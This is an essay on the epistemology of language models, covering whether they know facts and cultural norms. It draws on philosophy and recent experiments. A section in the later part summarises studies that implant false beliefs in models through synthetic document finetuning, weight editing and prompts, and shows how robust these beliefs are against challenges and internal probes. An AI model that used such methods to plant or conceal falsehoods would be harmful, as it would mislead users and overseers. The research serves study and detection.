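A reliabilist would object that a toddler knows her grandmother is in the next room, although she cannot justify anything. Someone who follows Sellars might reply that he was describing the knowledge people claim in words, which is also the kind in question when a chatbot writes that the Earth is round. But a chatbot asked how it knows this may mention the Earth's shadow on the Moon or ships that sink below the horizon. If justifying a claim means giving good reasons on request, models can often do it.

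Schlangen describes what language models may still lack. If you look past a friend and say "There is a tiger", you commit yourself to believing it, to having good grounds for the belief, and to whatever follows from it, such as that there is a mammal. If the animal turns out to be an oversized tabby cat, other people can correct you. Schlangen explains this with rules about what people ought to believe and say. Someone who sees an animal with certain features ought to believe that it is a tiger, and someone who believes that and wants to say so in English ought to say "tiger".

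A program trained to caption pictures can produce the right word without treating it as the word it ought to use. Schlangen calls this norm conformance and distinguishes it from norm participation, which involves treating the rules as reasons that speakers can offer, ask for and challenge. People do this constantly. One study of several languages found that people tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and another found that about half of infants' early attempts at communication led to some such repair. People sometimes dispute the rules themselves. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists classify them as fruit. Schlangen infers that greater accuracy alone won't turn conformance into participation, because outside a few fields there is no single correct set of labels for a program to match.

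Writing in 2022 about captioning programs and GPT-3, he said that a system would come closer to participation if it could maintain a coherent set of norms, use them to explain itself, and respond to corrections. Current assistants do some of this, though unevenly. They withdraw claims when users correct them, and they can argue either side of the tomato case. In these respects the gap has become a matter of degree. But better answers do not change his other point, that a system cannot suffer the consequences of its commitments, so the organisation that deploys it has to take responsibility for them.

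### A standing that no test could reveal

Fenoglio argues that whether a language model knows something depends entirely on answerability. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's idea by comparing conversation to keeping score. Each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. According to Fenoglio, when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps score. He holds that the person decides whether an answer is correct, that only people are responsible for acting on it, and that an answer nobody takes up has no standing.

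On this view, a hallucination such as an invented reference is text that the reader mistakenly trusted. It is not a false belief, because the model never committed itself to anything that could turn out false. By the same reasoning, the model is no more entitled to assert "the Earth is round" than "the Earth is flat", and only the reader's assessment distinguishes the two. Fenoglio is mainly concerned with communication, but the argument can be extended to knowledge. If knowing is a standing in the space of reasons, as Sellars held, and models have none, then they know nothing.

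On this view, no behavioural test could show that a model knows something. Fenoglio writes, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Knowing depends on the position a speaker occupies among people who can challenge and sanction one another, and a model could match a human expert in every answer without occupying that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position, but he denies that a system could earn one by becoming more capable.

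Familiar examples make this view seem less strange. Passing every medical exam does not make someone a licensed doctor, and a perfect forgery is not legal tender even if shops accept it. Fenoglio's conclusion also has an advantage over the octopus argument because it does not depend on predicting that models will fail at some task. Critics who make such predictions have to find another task when the models succeed. Treating a capable model as responsible for the harm it causes might also let its makers avoid blame, and Fenoglio's view discourages this.

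But knowledge does not seem much like a medical licence. We find out whether a neighbour knows the capital of France by asking her. Many people who ask whether models know things have in mind something that a model's answers could help show, so a definition under which those answers could never be evidence of knowledge does not address their question. Anyone who accepts that definition also can't cite invented references as evidence that models lack knowledge. Nor does the definition help a traveller choose between a model that is usually right about local customs and one that is usually wrong, since neither has any standing under it.

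Suppose a parliament made an AI system legally liable for its statements, with its own funds to pay damages. If this gave the system the standing it had lacked, it might begin overnight to know that the Earth is round, although its weights had not changed. Factivity, the rule that only truths can be known, also makes knowledge depend on things outside the knower. When a country drops its gift custom, people can no longer know that it has the custom. But in that case the fact itself has changed, while the new law would change only how people treat the system, which seems to have nothing to do with the shape of the Earth. Taking part in a community may matter more for knowing its norms, but the argument from standing is supposed to cover facts as well.

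People have known things without having the standing to say them. Courts in many places once refused to hear enslaved people as witnesses, but those people still knew what they had seen. A defender of the view that knowledge requires standing can reply that enslaved people held one another to account, which gave them standing without a court. That is a good reply, but it makes the required standing much less formal, and the defender then has to explain why a model that people question and correct all day still lacks it. The most likely explanation is that the model has nothing to lose, which is a good reason not to hold it responsible for an answer but a much weaker reason to deny that it knows the answer.

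## Whether knowing a norm differs from knowing a fact

Belonging to a community doesn't seem to affect whether someone knows the shape of the Earth, but it might affect whether they know the community's customs. If it does, a language model could know that the Earth is round but be unable to know that hosts in a particular country set gifts aside unopened.

Researchers who study language models and culture do not separate facts from norms consistently. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a 2024 survey of natural language processing, puts "knowledge" and "norms" in different categories, but one of its examples of knowledge is whether tofu pudding is sweet or salty by default. The answer depends on what people in a place expect when they order it, which brings it close to a norm. According to the survey, researchers also sometimes use "common sense" and "norms" interchangeably.

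### Norms as facts about groups

On the simplest view, knowing a norm is not deeply different from knowing a fact. To say that a group has a norm is to make a claim about what its members do and expect, which is true or false like any other claim about people. An anthropologist can know a group's birthday customs without having grown up with them. She could have learned them from a book, much as most people learn what the Earth's core is made of.

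Research on norms assumes that knowing a norm is a way of knowing a fact. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' answers with how norms actually differ between societies. Models can underestimate that variation only if it has a true value. For *ScopeBench* (2026), people judged whether norms were universal or specific to certain cultures, and their agreement reached 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *CultureForest* (2026) counts a model as having acquired a norm if it calls a statement of the norm true and the negation false, a test that would also work for a fact such as "the Earth is round".

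Models might still handle norms differently from facts internally. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how well models reason about obligation and permission with how well they reason about knowledge and certainty. Cognitive scientists commonly assume that people find the first kind of reasoning easier, but which kind the models did better on varied from task to task. This is only weak evidence that models handle norms and facts alike, because the tests concerned logical patterns, not the customs of any particular group.

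### Facts that depend on expectations

The gift custom would end if people stopped expecting it of one another, whereas the Earth would stay round even if everyone forgot its shape. A custom can also end quickly, and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which norms emerged and shifted within a single series of interactions.

Many scientific facts change, as norms do. The magnetic north pole drifts by tens of kilometres a year, so a model with old training text will give the wrong location, but nobody concludes that knowing where the pole is requires a special kind of knowledge. Some facts in economics also depend on expectations. A baker accepts a banknote only because he expects other people to accept it, and a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Dependence on expectations therefore doesn't distinguish norms from facts, though it does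 distinguish the social sciences from physics.

A chatbot's answer about a norm can also help make itself true. Suppose millions of people in the country ask a chatbot about the custom and get the answer that hosts wait. Some wavering hosts may decide that their guests must expect it, and on Bicchieri's account such beliefs help keep the norm in force. Some statements about facts, such as a central bank's inflation forecast, can have the same effect, though statements about the shape of the Earth cannot.

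Because customs change, a well-informed person should also accept a correction about a custom more readily than one about the shape of the Earth. If an emigrant's sister tells her that people at home now open presents at once, she may well be right to believe it, but she shouldn't believe that the Earth is now flat. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports experiments in which a prompt named a country and stated a norm that contradicted what the researchers took to be the right answer. The models followed the stated norm. When the researchers blocked its influence inside the network, the models returned to their original answers on questions they had previously got right. So the prompt had overridden what the models had learned without removing it, much as the emigrant still remembers the old custom after believing her sister. The experiments do not show whether a model changes its answer for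 a good reason, as she does, or would follow any instruction.

### When members of the group disagree

Suppose a country's grandparents all wait to open gifts, most couples under forty open them at once, and one region never had the custom. Then it is unclear whether "in this country gifts are not opened immediately" is true. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue in *Culture is Not Trivia* that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, a group of approaches that treat culture as something people continually make through interaction. On this view, every account of a culture is partial and there is no single "ground truth". They also reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers on language technology and culture from 2022 to 2024. Of these papers, 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture, and 28% reported that their chosen proxy was too coarse to capture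 differences within a group.

Much of this difficulty goes away if the claim is more precise. "Most people over sixty wait, and most people under forty don't" is either true or false, and a survey could find out which. Biologists also generalize loosely when they say "ducks lay eggs", since drakes never do, but the statement is acceptable. An unqualified "people there wait" in a model's answer to a traveller is the same kind of mistake as "all swans are white".

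However, people sometimes disagree about what their group is, and a survey can't settle that. Zhou and colleagues give an example from a study of Latina high school students. Lupe asks Patricia, in Spanish, what she is looking at, and Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish "ain't all that". The girls belong to rival gangs, and each treats good Spanish as a mark of being properly Mexican. Their quarrel over who speaks it well reinforces the idea that it matters. Similarly, if young hosts say that opening presents at once is "how we do it now" and their grandparents call it a foreign habit, the argument is part of how the custom changes or survives.

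Scientists have similar disputes. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and some of them still object. But both sides agree about Pluto's size and orbit, so the vote was only about the meaning of a word. In the quarrel over presents, too, everyone might agree about who waits and who doesn't, but disagree about whose practice counts as the country's. There may be no fact that settles this. If so, a model that described the split accurately would know everything there was to know, and would be wrong only if it said that one side was right.

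### What people leave out of their writing

Even if there is a fact about the custom, a model that learns from text may have no access to it. Zhou and colleagues argue that systems that extract cultural facts from what people write about cultures can learn only stereotypes. They use the linguistic idea of an index, a sign that points to a social group. Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink, where other Americans say "soda", is evidence that the speaker comes from the Midwest. Once people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a piece of cultural lore that they can repeat, joke about and get wrong. A program that collects such statements learns what their writers think about Midwesterners, but not the habits that nobody has remarked on.

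Lore about a group can also persist after the group's habits change. People may describe "authentic" residents of Pittsburgh as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sport. That image comes from the city's industrial working class, many of them from immigrant families, but many of today's residents work in hospitals and universities. Likewise, an etiquette guide for foreigners might still describe the gift custom long after hosts had given it up.

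This objection is strong against collecting statements of the form "in group X, people believe Y", but weaker against training a language model on text in general. A novel set in the country may have a character put a parcel on the sideboard and pour the tea, without explaining why. That passage shows the habit itself rather than an opinion about it, and a model trained on hundreds of such scenes could learn a custom that no guidebook mentions. "Stereotype" is also a technical term here for a form that people talk about, and a stereotype in that sense can be true.

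The evidence on whether customs go unwritten is mixed. *CARE* (2025) tested models with questions about Chinese culture. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B did best on social norms, as one would expect if Chinese text describes those norms well. But GPT-4o and the French model Mistral Large did about as well or better on questions of everyday common sense. *CARE* suggests that people often leave cultural common sense unstated in their own language. Foreigners have more reason to spell it out, so a model might learn the gift custom best from English-language guides to the country, the kind of text that Zhou and colleagues distrust.

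People also often enforce norms without words. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and exclusion among the usual penalties, none of which identifies the offense. A guest who offends her hosts may receive fewer invitations, and neither side is likely to write about it.

Formal rules are easier in this respect. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) contrasts general knowledge, which rests on shared experience and broad consensus, with normative knowledge, where every answer must be traceable to the text of a rule that applies to the case. The gift custom fits neither description well, because it is a rule but no document settles what it requires.

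Many customs are hard to learn from text because people leave them out of their writing, and the same is true of many ordinary facts about the physical world. Mahowald and colleagues' observation that people seldom write down what everybody knows applies to facts about balls and boxes as much as to customs about presents. Similarly, a chemist who has only a published recipe may need somebody to show her how to carry it out.

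### Applying a custom and accepting it

Knowing a norm may require being able to apply it, but teachers treat facts the same way. Someone who can recite the gift custom but has no idea what to do when a guest hands her flowers does not seem to know it very well. Similarly, if a student can recite Newton's laws but can't say what happens to a ball when the string holding it breaks, her teacher will probably tell her that she doesn't really know them.

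When a model applies a norm correctly, that is also ambiguous evidence that it knows the norm. In one case in *CultureForest*, a model judged a social scene correctly without mentioning the relevant norms it had available, including one about the order in which people greet each other. It reasoned instead that a structured ritual would be awkward in an informal setting between people who already knew each other. General knowledge of manners can therefore look like knowledge of a particular country's norms. A model may also have trouble with the idea of a rule itself. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent in inferring that an obligatory act is permitted. If a model says that a host must wait but does not agree that she may wait, it is hard to tell what it has learned about her obligation.

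A stronger requirement is that a person who knows a norm must accept it. This idea comes mainly from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished an internal from an external point of view on rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined an observer at a road junction who notices that cars usually stop when the light turns red. The observer can predict the traffic well, but he treats a red light only as a sign that cars will stop, just as dark clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat it as a signal and a reason to stop. They also criticise anyone who drives through it, and think such criticism is fair when they do so themselves. People who treat a rule in this way take the internal point of view towards it. They need not like the rule, and Hart allowed that they might accept it out of self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do.

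At the birthday party, the grandmother takes the internal point of view, unlike the anthropologist. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also mentions research on how the same norm looks different from inside and outside a community. A language model's training text contains both perspectives, in grandmothers' complaints and in guidebooks, so the model can write "you really shouldn't open that yet" as easily as "hosts there usually wait". We can't tell from the first sentence alone whether the model treats the rule as a reason or is predicting what a grandmother would say.

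Hart's distinction is compatible with knowing a norm without accepting it. Hart also described an observer who does not accept the rules but reports that the group accepts them. Unlike the observer who merely counts cars, this one understands that the members treat the rules as reasons. The anthropologist is this second kind of observer. To know that a group has a norm, she does not have to accept it herself, but she has to understand that its members do. Otherwise she couldn't tell the gift custom from a mere habit like brushing one's teeth.

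In this respect, knowing a norm requires less than knowing a fact. On the usual view that knowledge requires belief, someone who refuses to accept that the Earth is round does not know that it is. But a person can think the gift custom is ridiculous and still know it, because rejecting a rule is different from denying that other people have it.

The grandmother can tell at once whether it is greedy to shake a parcel or to ask what is in it. Other people don't seem to need to share her sense of what is greedy to extend the custom to new cases, since foreigners who live in a country for years often become good at such judgements without changing their own values. But they learn by seeing how people react to many cases, so a model that has read about only the common ones may well fail.

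### When two languages give opposite answers

So far I have assumed that "know" means the same in every language.

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* that knowing a norm does not differ from knowing a fact. They rely on an earlier study by Mizumoto, in which English and Japanese speakers read short stories and judged whether somebody knew how to do something. In one story, a person who has never skied learns about skiing from textbooks and videos, and 68% of the Japanese speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 19% of the English speakers. In another, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training, and 79% of the English speakers said that this person knows how, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers.

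Mizumoto and colleagues think the cause is language rather than the wider culture. The two gaps run in opposite directions, so a cultural explanation would need two large effects working against each other, and nobody has found such effects. According to an earlier linguistic analysis, the Japanese phrase for knowing how concerns how one ought to do something, while the English phrase is closer to being able to do it. If this explains the gaps, both groups are right by the standards of their own language.

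The researchers then put these stories and two similar ones, about swimming and cycling, to four chatbots in 2024. They asked each question five times in each language, and five more times if the answers varied. ChatGPT and Claude 3 answered "no" to nearly everything in both languages. Microsoft's Copilot answered most like human speakers, differing only on the Japanese swimming story. Google's Gemini followed no clear pattern. When the researchers pointed out that answers differed between the languages, the chatbots mostly treated the difference as an error. Gemini sometimes defended it, though not very coherently.

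ChatGPT and Copilot ran on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so Mizumoto and colleagues suspect that one company trained its product to give the same answer in every language, while the other trained its product to agree with the speakers of each. The evidence for deliberate policies is thin, consisting of four stories and a handful of trials. Different hidden instructions to the model might also explain the difference.

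The human results matter more for the idea that a multilingual model has one body of knowledge. If an accurate translation can turn a true sentence into a false one, a model can't safely learn "she knows how to ski" in Japanese and repeat it in English. A critic might reply that a translation that changes the truth of a sentence is not accurate, so the two groups are talking about different things and don't disagree. On either view, a model could still have a single body of knowledge about the skier, including that she has read the books and would probably fall, but it would need two concepts for describing her, as a bilingual person does. The gift custom doesn't raise this problem as long as "present" and "open" have close equivalents.

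Mizumoto and colleagues note that some scientific terms, such as "mass" and "energy", also came from ordinary language. But physicists in Tokyo and London now share definitions of these words, whereas nobody has defined "know" or "greedy" for all languages. The Japanese results also suggest that a model that has read every etiquette guide but never received a present might count in Japanese, but not in English, as knowing how to receive one. This is a guess, because the stories were about humans, not models.

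### Learning an unfamiliar culture

In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue that stored knowledge of customs matters less than the ability to cope with unfamiliar ones. They extend Bender and Koller's story of the octopus on the telegraph line by having two pairs of friends take turns on the line, each pair with its own shared past and way of talking. The octopus learns both patterns and can impersonate the friends on the far island. Then another shipwreck brings a newcomer, who asks to talk to a friend of his own.

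The octopus could say that the friend is not there, but a system that did this would refuse to serve anyone from an unfamiliar group. It could bluff, using the patterns it already has, but would soon sound incoherent. Saha and colleagues compare this to how models invent more about poorly represented cultures. It could go back to listening at fixed intervals, which resembles periodically retraining a model on new cultural data, but newcomers will not arrive on schedule. The best strategy is to notice that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going, and learn the new pattern from as few messages as possible.

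They prefer this strategy because there is no fixed number of cultures. Any combination of region, age, religion or interest can have its own practices, even one as narrow as dog lovers in Albuquerque, and those practices change. A model that scores well on the cultures in a test may therefore do badly on a culture the test left out. It needs what they call "variational awareness", a sense of how much practices differ and where, and it must be able to explain its assumptions and ask about the rest. If a user asks how to behave when her husband's family gives her a present, a competent assistant would ask where the family is from, because customs differ.

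They illustrate variational awareness with driving. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so a model should be unsure of the side until someone names a country, and then become sure. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability that the model assigns to each answer d. With logarithms to base 2, a split of two-thirds to one-third gives an entropy of 0.92, and certainty gives 0. Saha and colleagues take the entropy before a country is named and subtract the entropy after. A positive result means naming the country made the model more certain.

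A demonstration on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, used 25 questions about everyday practices, naming China, India, Iran, Kenya or the United States. On average, naming the country made the model slightly more certain for the United States (0.094) and clearly less certain for Iran (−0.293), where certainty rose on only 24% of the questions. The model nonetheless answered more of the questions about Iran correctly (44%) than those about the United States (36%). The results varied so much between questions that, on a rough calculation, only the average for Iran differs reliably from zero.

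The measure is also flawed because a model's probabilities reflect both gaps in what it has learned and the variety of human practice. A model that becomes less certain when given the word "Iran" may be wrongly treating American habits as universal, or its lower confidence may correctly reflect how little it has learned about Iran. If half the hosts in a country wait and half don't, a model that became certain when given the country's name would be wrong.

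Saha and colleagues say that culture also includes values, norms and conventions that "are not essentially factual", and that for lack of space they mainly discuss its factual side. But driving on the left is clearly a convention, and they treat it as a fact. Variational awareness is also partly factual knowledge that a model can learn from text, such as knowing that gift customs differ between countries. Their argument is a good reason for developers to teach models to ask questions, but it does not show that knowing a norm differs from knowing a fact.

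Wynn and colleagues tested whether models can learn unfamiliar norms by joining a group. They added a small model as a newcomer to a group of two others, which discussed hard exam questions and followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others answered only "No response." A record of past discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rule, even when the newcomer was a leading model. It did better with an added component that studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's messages to match, but the results varied greatly by rule and model.

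The researchers then gave individual members of the group harmless quirks that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. The newcomer copied these along with the rule, and the better it followed the rule, the more quirks it copied. It did not become more selective when the quirks interfered with its task. When replies were limited to 200 words and a quirk such as opening with a sonnet used up some of them, both its accuracy and its obedience to the rule fell sharply. Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer of them when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

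The experiment used invented rules in an artificial setting, so it provides little evidence about customs that a model has already read about. But it is relevant to what Hart's car-counting observer was missing, because a newcomer that can't tell an enforced rule from one member's quirk has learned how the group behaves but not which behaviour its members demand of one another.

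## How firmly models hold scientific and other facts

A language model may have a poor hold on a fact, just as a newcomer who copies whatever they last saw has a poor hold on a group's rules. On Nozick's account, a model would not know that the Earth is round if it stopped saying so as soon as a user objected, or if it answered correctly only when the question had its usual wording. But a firm hold on a claim is not enough for knowledge. People firmly believe many falsehoods, and researchers have found that they can make models hold firmly to falsehoods too.

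### False facts that researchers implant

Meng and colleagues edited single connections in a model, such as the one between the Eiffel Tower and Paris. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of editing with two other ways of getting a model to accept something false. The paper used 24 false facts, some much easier to believe than others. One was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, which little in a model's training text would contradict if that text ends before then. The claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane is wrong but sounds plausible, while the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicts basic physics. For each false fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

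The simplest of the three methods was to put the falsehood in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions written by another model. For the second, the researchers changed the model's weights directly with AlphaEdit, a recent editing technique. The third was synthetic document finetuning. The researchers had a model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the falsehood were true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

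Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks that depended indirectly on a falsehood, to see whether it would use the falsehood as well as repeat it. One falsehood was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For that one, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Both the prompt and the documents usually led the model to answer as if the falsehood were true, but direct editing worked poorly.

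That last result supports the objection that editing one fact may not change the model's handling of facts that follow from it. Such a failure counts against saying that the model believes the edited fact, but not against saying that it has tacit knowledge of it in Davies's sense. However, the comparison was difficult for AlphaEdit because the researchers had to break each long description into single-sentence edits, and a technique designed for one claim at a time may work poorly on many connected claims.

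When challenged, models that had the falsehood only in their prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on the documents mostly kept it, and some defended it with details from the invented world. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Longer reasoning before answering had almost no effect when Slocum and colleagues tested it with another model, Qwen3-32B, on six of the false facts.

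Training instilled falsehoods less firmly when they contradicted basic science. The researchers trained a model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance would cut its pull to an eighth. Gravity actually varies as 1/r², so doubling the distance cuts its pull to a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as the mistake. It seems to have learned to give answers that fit the false law without fully treating the law as true.

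Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activations to separate true from false general knowledge. These probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, again except for the most blatant falsehoods. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together and trained probes to find any difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed every false claim about events after the model's training text ended and three of the five about earlier events. Finding a difference doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claims, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

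These experiments support the view that models have beliefs. A state that affects code, estimates and arguments, and survives four rounds of objections, does much of what philosophers expect a belief to do. The experiments do not show that models know things, because all of these claims were false. They also come close to testing whether a model's answers depend on its training text. The model's answers about Roman concrete matched whichever documents it was trained on. But 40,000 documents were not quite enough to make it accept a false law of gravity, presumably because so much of its original training text, about orbits, tides and satellites, fits only the true law. If that explanation is right, the shape of the Earth should be among the facts a model holds most firmly. Slocum and colleagues tested separate factual claims and say that their results may not extend to beliefs about norms.

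Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, extended the method so that one model would accept any fact placed between a pair of markers in its prompt. They wrote about ten thousand false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on documents about them, putting the relevant fact before each document. They then put new false facts in the prompt and asked the model simple questions about them. They counted an answer only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt. The original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on ten thousand.

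These switchable beliefs were weaker than those that Slocum and colleagues' method produces. When a user asked the model whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it retracted its claim more often than models trained on a single falsehood. Its internal activity nevertheless showed little sign of doubt. Sutradhar and Roger used a technique called the Jacobian lens to check whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity as it answered. They found these words in the original model but hardly at all in the trained one.

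With special training, a model may be able to take up a belief for one conversation because the prompt states it, which a person can't do. If so, the belief seems to belong partly to the prompt, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks of the model itself as the believer. When the original model went along with a fact in the markers, it nearly always identified where the fact had come from. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a version by rewarding it for not mentioning the prompt, but they warn that its scores are less trustworthy because the reward was so close to what they were measuring.

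None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026. Slocum and colleagues report that larger models hold implanted facts at least as deeply as smaller ones, but the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters, or weights. The follow-up found similar trends in two further models, both smaller. Outside researchers cannot easily repeat this work on the companies' flagship assistants because they have no access to the weights.

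### Facts that a model recognises but does not say

A model may also carry information that never appears in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested for this by treating knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They take all the pairs that consist of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer to a question, and calculate:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

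The score can come from the observable probabilities that the model assigns to words or from a probe of its internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than any score based on those probabilities.

They put about 1,700 questions to each of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked who someone's spouse was, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label released a record. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions so it could not learn the answers. It ranked the answers better than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. K was 40% higher on average, but 57% higher for Gemma and only 14% higher for Llama.

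One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. In 1,000 attempts, it never wrote "Volvo Buses", the answer in the reference data. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe ranked it higher in all eight. In about 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one.

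Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. It is also like leaving a question blank in a written exam when one would have picked the right answer from a list, and most teachers would give a pupil some credit for that. But "perfectly knows", the paper's description of the 9%, seems too generous. In the Volvo case, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, and every other answer less than 0.1. It ranked the right answer first but rated it slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A person with that level of confidence has a good hunch, which falls short of the outright belief that the traditional analysis requires.

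Hidden knowledge also fails the requirement that a model use the state in producing its output, because the information didn't reach the answer. It would not be a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, at least in this setting. The finding still counts against the view that a model contains nothing beyond the probabilities of words. It also has some practical value. Choosing whichever of the 1,000 answers the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answers that the models had never written. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and the cost of collecting so many answers kept Gekhman and colleagues from trying larger ones. How much hidden knowledge the assistants of 2026 have is an open question.

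### The same fact in other words

Gekhman and colleagues define K as an average over every way of asking a question, so a model that ranks the answers perfectly for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Which city is the capital of France?" does not fully know the capital. To save compute, they tested only one wording of each question, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model that knows a fact under one wording also knows it under another.

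Older research suggested that models often could not draw even simple inferences from facts they had learned in training. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes experiments with models that learn by filling in missing words. If the prompt contained "A robin is a bird", such a model could infer that robins can fly. If the same sentence appeared in the training data instead, "Robins can fly" became no more probable. Slocum and colleagues' models were much better at drawing consequences from what they had learned in training. One reason may be that the training documents presented each falsehood in many different ways. The researchers found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single text. A model can probably use a fact more easily in a new context if the fact appeared in many contexts during training.

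Recent models are more consistent than earlier ones, judging by a test in which they answer several versions of a question about what the people in a scene believe. A model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that the best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also score above 60. People score 87.5 and do about equally well on each version, while the models still get some versions right and others wrong. Because this test is about other people's beliefs, a model might be more consistent about the shape of the Earth, which appears far more often in its training data.

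### Common facts and rare ones

How firmly a model holds a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appeared in its training text. For most models, nobody outside the company can check this, because the training text is secret. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, avoided this problem by studying nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. They took questions from two standard sets, one based on Google searches and the other on Wikipedia, and looked for the answers in the collection. A search program found up to 100 likely pages for each question, and a language model then checked whether the matching passages answered it, so that "Paris" on a page about a song called "Paris" would not count. About two-thirds of the Google questions and 71% of the Wikipedia questions had an answer in the training text.

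The researchers grouped these questions by how many pages answered them, from one to five pages up to more than fifty. With search turned off, the larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on the most common answers as on the rarest. The smallest models, with about 560 million parameters, got almost every question wrong, however common the answer was.

This correlation could have another cause, since facts that people write about often may also be easier to guess. But on questions whose answers Gu and colleagues did not find in the training text, the model they checked gave the exact answer only about 1% of the time, so guessing can't explain much of its success. Better evidence that the documents cause the correct answers comes from an experiment cited in the 2023 survey, in which researchers removed the relevant documents before training and accuracy fell. *Tracing Multilingual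 Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same link between frequency and recall in every language it examined, from early in training onwards.

The results help a reliabilist argue that models know common facts, but make it harder to argue that they know things in general. Even when the answer was in the training text, the best nanochat model got only 28% of the Google questions right. Answering from memory is an unreliable process in this model, but it is more reliable for things that dozens of pages explain, and reliabilists have long disagreed about how narrowly to describe the process that matters. A correct answer about a rare fact need not be luck either. A pupil who read ten dates and remembers only one is not guessing when she gives it. Asking her again in other words, on another day, would help to show whether she had guessed, and the same test would work for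 a model.

Gu and colleagues counted pages that gave the right answer but not pages that gave a wrong one. A model that learns by repetition, however, should learn a popular myth as readily as a popular fact, and the experiments with synthetic documents suggest that it can. So a model's reliability on common topics depends on people mostly writing what is true about them. That is a safe assumption for the shape of the Earth, but less so for a small country's gift custom if a few guidebooks have copied their descriptions of it from one another.

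Giving the model a passage that contains the answer reduces the effect of frequency. One nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters went from 23% to 49% on the Google questions when the prompt included the relevant passage. An irrelevant passage alone lowered its accuracy to 19%, and the relevant passage followed by four irrelevant ones gave 38%. Irrelevant text easily lowers the accuracy of a model this small, and the assistants people use in 2026 are vastly larger. Larger models remember more of their training data, as the nanochat family shows, so a large assistant probably needs fewer pages to learn a fact, but Gu and colleagues' experiments don't show how many.

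### Belief, knowledge and fact

A well-known test of language models examines how well they understand what knowledge is, although reports of it can give the impression that it shows how little they know. Someone can know many facts and still have a poor grasp of what knowledge is. A toddler, for example, knows that her grandmother is in the next room long before she can explain the difference between knowing and believing.

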